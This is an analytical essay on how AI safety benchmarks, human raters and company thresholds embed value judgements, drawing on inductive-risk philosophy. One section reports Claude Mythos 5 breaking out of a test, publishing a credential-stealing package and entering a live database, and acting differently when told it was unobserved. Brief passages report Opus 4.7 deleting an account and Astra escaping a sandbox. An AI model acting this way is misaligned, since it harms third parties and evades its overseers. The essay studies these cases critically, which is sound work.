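*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five popular harm benchmarks. Each has its own prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and its own scorer. All five take their categories of harm from major AI providers' usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model, so one might expect similar results.

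The researchers paired each of five prompt sets with each of five scorers and tested 13 openly downloadable models on all 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between scorers came from the scoring rather than from variation in the model's answers.

For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the scorers gave these results:

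| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Not refusing, and being specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Complying to a high degree with a request that breaks the policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Containing specific harmful details | about 12% |

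Someone who quoted only one of these percentages could make the same models look fairly safe or almost entirely unsafe.

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in definitions. A reply that explains in general terms why people fall for phone scams gives "some level of answer" but no specific harmful details, so it could fail one test and pass another without either scorer making a mistake. StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI all use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, yet their results range from 29% to 45%.

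The 97% may be partly a mistake, though. The ForbiddenQuestions judge, a small, old model called ChatGLM2-6B, also rated nearly everything unsafe on the other benchmarks' prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell consider it no longer able to distinguish between current models' replies, and they left it out of their model rankings.

Even without it, the rankings changed. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. Between these extremes, a model adapted for finance moved nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. These benchmarks would therefore be less useful to a bank choosing between two reasonably safe models than to someone trying to identify a very unsafe one.

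A model's unsafe rate typically varied more across scorers (15.5 percentage points) than across sets of prompts (9.9 points). But scorers mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive. The models were also small and far behind the systems for which companies publish system cards. A larger model that writes more careful refusals might increase or reduce disagreement between scorers.

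### Does a privacy score measure privacy?

The researchers also checked whether scores for a category of harm measure that category, using a method that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. Suppose a psychologist measures shyness and anger in two ways, with a questionnaire and by asking people's friends. If both methods measure shyness, people who score as shy on the questionnaire should also seem shy to their friends. The two sets of shyness scores should also agree more closely than the questionnaire's shyness and anger scores do. If they don't, the questionnaire may mostly be measuring something else, such as how willing people are to tick "yes".

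In the AI version, the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranked the models for that category and for other categories.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
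|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud scores passed the test, but privacy scores failed it badly. A model's poor privacy score on one benchmark is a weak predictor of its score on another benchmark's privacy questions, and a better predictor of its scores on the first benchmark's questions about other harms.

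Four of the ten categories passed, but three did so by less than 0.01, which means very little with 13 models. Fraud's pass is less impressive than its figure of 0.842 suggests, because the comparison figure is also high. Models that help with fraud tend to help with everything else, so a fraud score may mostly measure a general readiness to comply. Privacy, hate and political campaigning failed by much larger margins, so those results are harder to dismiss.

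Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, but two benchmarks can put quite different questions under "privacy". If one has questions about how to find a stranger's address and another has questions about how governments use cameras, a model could do well on the first and badly on the second even if everyone had the same values. So the results don't show that people agree about fraud and disagree about privacy. The researchers call this part of their study exploratory because of this problem with matching by label.

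### Mistakes, definitions and values

Two scorers may disagree about a reply for at least three reasons. One may have misapplied its own rule, their rules may differ because they measure different things, or the people who wrote the rules may care about different things. Only the last is a disagreement about values, and the percentages alone can't show which reason applies.

Mistakes in applying a scoring rule are the easiest to find, because people can apply the rule by hand to a sample of replies and compare their results with the AI judge's. If ChatGLM2-6B marked plain refusals as answers, it broke the rule, whatever anyone thinks of the rule. Testers can also change something that ought not to affect the score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted AI judges' preferences by up to 98%, though hardly anyone believes an apology makes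 instructions for fraud that much safer.

Testers could check whether different definitions cause the disagreement by giving both judges the same rule. If the disagreement disappears, the old rules caused it. The study of the five benchmarks couldn't test this because it moved each scorer's judge, rubric, scale and examples together.

People disagree about values when they know what each rule would catch, want the score for the same purpose, and still prefer different rules. Some of the prompts that divided the scorers most asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches could reveal private information. Some scorers penalised a substantial explanation, while others penalised only responses that gave practical steps. Suppose one tester wants to penalise explanations because she thinks stalkers would use them. If a trial shows that such explanations don't help stalkers and she changes her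 mind, the disagreement was factual. If she still objects because she thinks a company shouldn't discuss spying on people at all, the disagreement is about values and more trials won't resolve it.

### What human raters disagree about

Professional raters disagree about replies too, and researchers have tried to sort their disagreements in much the same way. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish operational failures, where a rater misunderstands the task, from ambiguous policies and from differences in values. They studied 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated by 123 people. They looked for simple rules that would reproduce each person's ratings, such as "unsafe if the model asks a follow-up question about a harmful topic", and compared them with rules that reproduced experts' ratings.

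Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something vile, even though the chatbot had answered well. Their task was to judge the chatbot's reply, so this was a mistake. Others marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user. The experts considered this safe, but the policy was unclear about whether a change of subject was good enough. Oesterling and colleagues classify this case as ambiguity.

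Their examples of differences in values are less convincing. In one, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and later asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. This reply matched the rule that distinguished millennial raters from older ones, and millennials were more likely to call it unsafe. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called this unsafe, and those with no more than a high school education called it safe. These groups may have different values or different beliefs about what happens to people who treat a cough with tea, and we can't tell which from the difference in their ratings alone.

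Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often requires a value judgement. Once a company decides whether changing the subject is good enough, every rater can apply the new rule, but later readers may not see that the rule rests on a value judgement.

Majority voting, the usual way of combining ratings, produces a single label of "safe" or "unsafe" that hides both mistakes and reasonable disagreement among raters. The label is wrong if sixty raters out of a hundred misread the instructions, and if forty object to a reply for good reasons that the others don't share, it leaves out their objection.

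For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 for a question about Seattle's weather to 100 for a question about trafficking children. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about what academic papers record about self-harm. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved danger to a child, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits, including their politics, education and answers to values questionnaires, explained only about 2%.

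This suggests that harm ratings depend much more on what a request says than on who reads it. But the researchers had chosen prompts that ranged from harmless to appalling, so differences between prompts were bound to explain a good deal of the variation. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Some of it could come from values that a short questionnaire misses, and some from bored participants rating carelessly.

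Agreement also depends on the kind of harm being tested. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, age groups differed little over explicit or violent pictures, but Generation Z raters flagged more pictures as biased than millennials or Generation X did. Similarly, in the five benchmarks, scores for physical harm agreed far better than scores for hate.

Expertise doesn't necessarily remove disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable agreement on whether AI replies about mental health were therapeutically appropriate. It describes the disagreement as normative and attributes it to different professional frameworks. Such frameworks probably contain factual beliefs about which treatments work as well as views about what a therapist owes a patient, so better evidence might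 resolve some of the disagreement.

### Is the dog large, or does it break the rule?

Someone who thinks facts and standards can be cleanly separated might try to avoid arguments about harm by asking raters only about facts. Raters would record whether a reply names a chemical or gives a quantity, rather than judge whether it is harmful, and a computer would work out the verdict from their answers. If the separation holds, the verdicts should match those of people asked directly whether a reply breaks the rule.

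In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on simpler material. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group said whether an item had these features, without seeing the code. Another group saw the code and said whether the item broke it. For each code, 20 people in each group judged every one of 2,000 items.

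People were less likely to find a violation when the researchers asked about the rule than when they asked for a description. For meals and dogs, the gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points. People asked about the rule were even less likely to say that the features were present, so a dog that looked large to someone describing a photograph could look acceptable to someone enforcing a rule against large dogs. Telling the people giving descriptions what the descriptions were for did not close the gap.

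Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgement does not divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. They suggest that people may give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. For example, wrongly enforcing a rule about dogs could make an owner lose their home, whereas misdescribing a dog is only an error.

This is awkward for separatists, but it doesn't refute them. "Large" is vague, and a rule against dogs over 20 kilograms would probably produce a much smaller gap if raters could weigh the dogs. The experiment does show that a checklist of features can be a poor substitute for people's verdicts. If the same pattern holds for AI replies, a benchmark that calculates harm from such a checklist will report more harm than people would if asked directly. The score might still be correct as a measure of the checklist features, as long as nobody presents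 it as a measure of what people consider harmful.

### An insult and a weapon

After sorting replies into safe and unsafe, evaluators still have to combine the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels, based on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgement or on labels from an AI model, or gave no reason.

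Ignoring severity when scoring failures is itself a value judgement. Suppose model A fails 10 of 100 tests, each time by insulting someone, and model B fails 5, each time by giving usable instructions for a weapon. A pass-fail rate makes B look twice as safe. If each weapon failure counts as much as two insults, the models tie, and if it counts as much as a hundred, B scores fifty times worse than A. A pass-fail rate counts both kinds of failure equally, which few people would choose to do. A tester can avoid choosing a weight by publishing a separate count for each kind of failure.

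Yu and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as "normative rather than descriptive". In their example, GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, but people may judge it worse because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. The example seems to combine a descriptive question, whether GPT-5 can help design a weapon, with a normative judgement that this ability makes it worse. A safety benchmark usually contains both, so its result is a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense, and calling it simply normative overlooks the descriptive part.

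Taking a severity scale from a developer's own usage policy would let readers compare the values in the test with those the company has published. But the policy would have to be much more detailed than most rules against "fraud" or "hate". The five harm benchmarks all started from such policies, and their scorers still differed widely on the same replies. A company can sincerely publish a goal and still leave most of the value judgements to whoever writes the scorer.

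### A reasonable person who knows everything

Harm tests mostly assess what a model writes or does. Developers also want to know whether a model is misaligned, which roughly means disposed to act in ways its makers did not intend and would not accept. Anthropic defined the term in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in that report.

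Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It applies to a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context, and it has two conditions:

- A reasonable person with full understanding of the situation would consider the computation unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave).
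- The computation influences the model's output, or could plausibly do so.

The influence condition is a claim about cause and effect, so it is positive, though it may be very hard to test. The reasonable-person condition also looks positive at first, because it predicts what such a person would think. If Anthropic had named a panel of 50 people, anyone could count their votes, as they could with a panel that rates medical advice.

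But nobody could assemble such a panel. According to the definition, full understanding might require tools for reading a model's internal workings that don't exist yet. "Reasonable" also doesn't mean "average". We would exclude someone who approved of a model blackmailing its users as unreasonable, however well informed they were, and we would do so partly because of their values.

People often disagree about an AI model's conduct because they know different things about it. Requiring full understanding would remove those disagreements and leave mainly the ones about values. Suppose a model doing a company's accounts reads an executive's private messages without permission, finds evidence of fraud and sends it to the police. Two reasonable people who know every detail could still disagree about whether this was unethical, and the definition as quoted has no rule for settling that disagreement.

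Other parts require only what Nagel called characterising judgements, as when a lawyer says whether conduct is illegal or an auditor compares a computation with the constitution. But the auditor still has to interpret any ethical words in the constitution, and the result applies only to models that are supposed to follow it, so the same computation might count as misaligned in Claude but not in another company's model.

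Mowshowitz likes the definition but would change it in two ways. He would replace the constitution with whatever standard the developer intended its model to meet, so that other companies could use the definition. He would also require the reasonable person to find the computation unjustified on reflection, because sometimes every available option breaks a rule. The second change would make the definition fairer and more evaluative, because an auditor who found a broken rule would still have to judge whether breaking it was justified. He adds that, on this view, an honest mistake is not misalignment. An auditor may therefore have to find out whether a model knew what it was doing before calling it misaligned.

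### What Claude Mythos 5 did

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

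The model found credentials that gave it access to the internet. It spent most of the session trying to register an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software, so that it could publish code there. It looked for a phone number, tried to use other people's payment credentials, and eventually found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The code it published was designed to collect login details from any computer that installed it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. The model used login details from one of them to enter that company's live database.

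That account uses hardly any words that approve or disapprove. Anthropic calls the code a "malicious package", but a description of what the code was designed to do could easily replace "malicious". Cruelty is different, because every neutral description of it seems to leave something out. Anthropic has also released the transcript, so anyone can check the account against it.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It uses "biased reasoning" to mean interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help to justify an action. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. At one point it remarked that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it probably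 came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence only three times, or about 1% of the time.

The gap between 79% and 1% is a finding, but calling the model "biased" adds a judgement that it should have weighed the evidence differently. Arguably it had a reason not to, since the instructions had ruled out internet access and a good simulation is supposed to look real. Anthropic also found that the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that operators would not read its answer, which is harder to excuse. This dispute is about epistemic values of the kind Putnam discussed, not about how bad it is to break into a database.

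Recklessness is different. The researchers reran the model many times from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, giving it stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. It stopped trying to upload the code by the original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

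These results show that the model's actions barely changed when it acknowledged a greater chance of harm. Whether that is reckless depends on how much risk to strangers is acceptable for an exercise. When asked at one point how likely it was that its target was real, the model answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when asked why it was continuing. Nearly everyone would call it reckless to take even a 2% chance of attacking a stranger to win a game. That agreement makes the value judgement easy to overlook, but the verdict still depends on what the risk is for, as it does when judging whether an operation is safe.

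Anthropic's view of the incidents had changed since July, when it relied on the model's statements that it was in a simulation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The later experiments gave Anthropic reasons to doubt those statements, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. Anthropic could change its verdict without changing its values because the verdict depended on a factual claim about the model that was wrong or at least overstated.

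That fact is still uncertain. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it had doubts it did not write down, and Anthropic warns that it could not check all of its AI graders' results by hand. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that everything was simulated, some of its conduct looks more like a mistake. People who disagree about whether it was misaligned may therefore be disagreeing about what happened inside the model, even if they would judge a human hacker the same way.

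Values matter more in the comparison between incidents. Anthropic rated features of three of them on a scale from green to red, and described the ratings as subjective. Mythos 5 received red for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It received green for this and yellow for its lack of concern about the effects, yet it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. Someone who worries most about models deceiving themselves or their overseers will probably agree that Mythos 5 was worse, but the person whose account was deleted could accept all the same facts and rate the models differently.

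## Whether deciding how much evidence is enough belongs to measurement

Anthropic was still unsure what Claude Mythos 5 had believed when it judged that the model had been reckless. It would never have reached a verdict if it had waited for certainty, so it had to decide that its evidence was good enough. Even a tester with a flawless scorer and an undisputed definition of harm would face the same kind of decision. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and many think that managing it requires judging how bad each mistake would be.

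### Belt buckles and poison

Rudner (1953) gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"). He thought defenders of value-free science could too easily answer critics who pointed only to scientists' biases and choice of problems, so he looked for a value judgement within scientific work itself.

Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Since no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary moral sense of "bad". In his example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

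Statisticians make a similar decision when they choose a significance level. When there is no real effect, a researcher who uses the 5% level will still report one about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

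Rudner was describing what a sound method requires, not how scientists actually think. A toxicologist might use the 5% level out of habit, but Rudner thought that choosing it by habit or intuition left an essential part of scientific method uncontrolled. Like Myrdal, he wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making.

### One vaccine for children and monkeys

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgements. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses.

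In Jeffrey's example, a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so if the laboratory declares the batch clean or unclean, it will fail one of them. Applying the children's standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then reject vaccine that was good enough for a monkey. Jeffrey's solution was for the laboratory to report the probability that the batch is clean and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do.

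To make such a decision, Jeffrey used the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the greatest expected value. It gives a simple rule for deciding whether to treat an AI model as dangerous. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. A false alarm means treating a harmless model as dangerous, and causes a loss F through delays and needless safeguards. A miss means treating a dangerous model as harmless, and causes a loss M. Each loss is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the right decision.

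- Treating the model as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F.
- Treating it as harmless has an expected cost of p × M.

Caution is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

**p > F / (F + M)**

Two evaluators could both put the probability at 5% but disagree about how bad a miss would be. The cautious one thinks it would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the bolder one thinks 9 times.

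| | Cautious evaluator | Bolder evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a miss | 99 | 9 |
| Probability above which to treat the model as dangerous | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of treating it as dangerous | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of treating it as harmless | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Decision | Treat as dangerous | Treat as harmless |

They agree about the model, the evidence and the arithmetic. More testing might end their disagreement by moving the estimate below 1% or above 10%, but it could not show which bar is right. So "the probability is 5%" could pass the separatists' test, which is that people with opposite hopes reach the same answer, but "the model is dangerous enough to act on" fails it.

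The rule also assumes that the evaluators want to minimize expected loss. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome might instead use the minimax criterion and choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Applying it directly to these two actions means choosing the cautious one whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, even if p is one in a billion. Jeffrey considered minimax too pessimistic as a general policy, but accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and admitted he had no account of when.

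### Is "5%" a finding?

Rudner had already considered the idea that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. That hypothesis could be wrong too, and the mistake could hurt someone.

Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his own view. He also acknowledged that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to get from evidence to a probability, and that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. He wrote that these difficulties might defeat his proposal but could not justify the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

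Jeffrey has the stronger argument. A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain may be badly wrong, but she doesn't need to think about picnics to make the estimate. If she raised it to 20% because a wet picnic would be a disaster, people who care about picnics would count the disaster twice, once in her estimate and once in their own decision. The stakes do matter when she decides whether to spend another hour improving the forecast, just as a tester needs some idea of the stakes to decide when to stop testing.

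In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a stronger version of Rudner's reply by distinguishing private from public decisions. This distinction matters for a system card because a tester may come to believe that the probability is about 5% without choosing to, but she does choose to publish a figure, and she can foresee that people will rely on it.

### Accepting a claim without acting on it

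The philosopher Isaac Levi disliked both positions. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting one is different from acting on it. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, explains and largely defends Levi's view. In Audi's version of the drug example, a scientist accepts that a drug is not toxic and hopes patients will eventually use it, but refuses to support its general use until there is more evidence.

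Levi granted that a scientist needs some minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but he denied that this minimum has to depend on the scientist's own values or an employer's. It could come from the standards of inference that scientists have committed themselves to. Scientists may need to make a value judgement to adopt those standards, but they don't need to make another to apply them. In his 1960 article, Levi left open whether the standards would give every investigator the same minimum.

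Audi points out that a minimum probability can cause trouble on its own. If we accept everything that is at least 99.9% probable, then in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets we must accept of each ticket that it will lose, even though one of them will win. A security team could make the same mistake if it is 99.9% sure that each of 1,000 independent ways into a system is closed. The chance that at least one is open is about 63%, so the team cannot conclude from its separate judgments that the system is secure.

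Levi's distinction works well for a researcher with no practical aim, but it is harder to use with a safety framework because the framework attaches an action to the finding. A developer could avoid this problem by recording what its researchers believe separately from whether stronger safeguards apply.

Philosophers have not settled this question. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Rudner's recent defenders have failed to refute either Jeffrey or Levi. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that some versions of the argument are weak but argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

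### No failures in 300 attempts

Safety testers directly face Rudner's question about significance levels. If a tester tries 300 times to get past a model's safeguards and fails every time, the safeguards are evidently good, but nobody can conclude that they never fail.

If the true failure rate is u and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − u)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a tester who sees no failures can report an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the upper bound is about 1.5%, because a failure rate that high would give no failures only 1% of the time.

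The choice of confidence level can determine whether the safeguards pass. If the company's limit is a failure rate of 1.2%, they pass at 95% confidence but fail at 99%. To pass at 99%, they would have to go 382 attempts without a failure.

Calculating either bound from 300 attempts is arithmetic, but it assumes that the attempts were independent, which is a question of fact. If the tester wrote 30 prompts and reworded each one ten times, and the rewording never made a difference, there were effectively only 30 attempts, and the bound at 95% confidence rises to about 9.5%. The 1.2% limit and the confidence level are choices, and sensible reasons for them will include the consequences of a failure and the cost of further testing.

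The 95% figure describes how often a test like this would mislead us, not how likely the safeguards are to be bad, which is the probability Jeffrey wanted. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a starting estimate of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the failure rate can only be 1% or zero. A tester who began by thinking the two equally likely now gives the 1% rate a probability of about 5%. A tester who was 90% sure of the 1% rate, perhaps because earlier models had failed that often, now gives it about 31%.

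These testers disagree after seeing the same 300 attempts because they started with different beliefs about the safeguards, not because of their values. Someone could investigate whether the record of earlier models justifies either initial belief.

### Fifty rats and a vote

Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that value judgments can be left until after the probability has been estimated. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that they often can't be. Her examples come from research on dioxins, industrial pollutants that cause cancer in laboratory animals.

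Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in 1978 with 50 female rats at each dose. Suppose the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. A group of 50 would then have about a 60% chance of containing no extra case, so the study could not reliably detect the effect. But that risk would matter a great deal if millions of people were exposed to it. Larger groups would make the effect easier to detect, but by Douglas's figures a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

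Pathologists then had to decide which growths in the rats' livers were cancerous. Three separate evaluations of the same slides gave different counts. In the third, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists settled the slides they disagreed on by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which risks people's health. One who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous, which risks needless costs for industry.

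Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally reduce this problem. But at the two higher doses the livers showed other damage that an expert could recognise, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups.

The evidence was also consistent with two theories. Under one, dioxin is harmless below some threshold, so regulators can allow small amounts. Under the other, the risk only shrinks as the dose falls, so no amount is perfectly safe. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

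The probability of cancer that an official receives already depends on these decisions, and the official may be unable to undo them. Testing an AI model involves similar decisions. Someone has to decide whether a model's attack program counts as working if it succeeds in three attempts out of ten, and whether to repeat a run that crashes halfway through, count it as a failure or throw it out.

Douglas thinks values enter when scientists decide which errors to guard against. She doesn't think that wanting a chemical to be safe is evidence that it is. In this she follows Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk" and held that value judgements lend no support to a hypothesis. She thinks scientists can safely ignore the social consequences of a mistake when there is almost no chance of making one, or when it would affect nobody outside the laboratory.

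A separatist would tell the pathologists to publish two counts, one with the borderline growths and one without. That would have helped here, but it becomes impractical when there are many doubtful choices, because ten independent choices with two options each produce 1,024 versions of the result.

### Hedging

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by stating their uncertainties and wording their findings carefully. Betz takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his model. On this approach, a tester who doesn't trust a single figure could say that the probability of danger is between 2% and 20%.

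The cautious evaluator, whose bar is 1%, can act on that range immediately because all of it is above the bar, but the bolder evaluator, whose bar is 10%, can't. If the tester is unsure of the range, she can widen it until it is almost certainly right. But a range of "between 0.1% and 60%" would help neither evaluator, so she has to balance the risk that the range is wrong against the risk that it is too wide to be useful.

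A reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Developers certainly have to, because although a system card can report a range, the people running a training cluster need to know whether the stricter safeguards apply now.

### What OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its highest grade, "Critical", for models that could create a new kind of threat. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

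On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level of capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

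Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to almost any capable model, because tests never produce certainty. OpenAI must have meant that it could not rule out Critical capability to the standard it required. It published neither that standard nor a probability, which makes its values hard to infer. If it thought there was a 5% chance that Astra was Critical, then under the rule above its caution made sense only if a miss was at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it thought the chance was 50%, a miss only had to be as bad as a false alarm. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether OpenAI thought Critical capability was likely or considered a miss much worse than a false alarm.

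According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to research, and many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI took these precautions partly because of the doubt about Astra and partly because of the July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

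The same document gives a clear rule for handling doubt. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule reflects a judgement that needless pauses are better than missed breaches. Staff don't have to make that judgement again, but they still have to decide what counts as conclusive.

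By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence and believed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also combined several flaws to take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. With evidence like this, the cautious and the bolder evaluator would probably agree, as Douglas would expect when little uncertainty remains. The difference between their values had mattered most in early August, when OpenAI had less evidence.

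OpenAI then had to make the same type of decision about whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and concluded that they did. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can tell from the 91.5% figure whether that is sufficient, and OpenAI also relied on several other layers of protection. It did say that it preferred to err on the side of caution at launch, warning users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

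### "More subjective than we would like"

Anthropic had faced a similar doubt six months earlier and reached a different kind of verdict. Its AI R&D-4 threshold concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

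"Subjective" could mean two things here. Researchers may have had to guess how well the model would do a junior colleague's job over several months, which is a difficult factual question. They may also have had to decide how sure they needed to be, or how much of the job counts as "fully" automating it. Better tests would improve the guess, but Anthropic would still have to decide how sure to be.

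Anthropic's solution was to make the verdict matter less. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 alongside the statement. This is sensible under the decision rule, because writing a needless report is a much smaller burden than needlessly halting a project. If omitting a needed report would be 999 times as bad as writing a needless one, the probability required to justify a report falls to 0.1%, and the company can write it without first settling whether the model has crossed the threshold.

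That works only for cheap precautions. Anthropic couldn't remove the value judgement from a decision to stop training a model by stopping every time.

OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", while Anthropic ruled its threshold out on admittedly subjective grounds. This doesn't show that OpenAI was more cautious, because the thresholds covered different dangers, the evidence was different, and neither company published a probability. They might have had the same values and different estimates.

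### When the tester also decides

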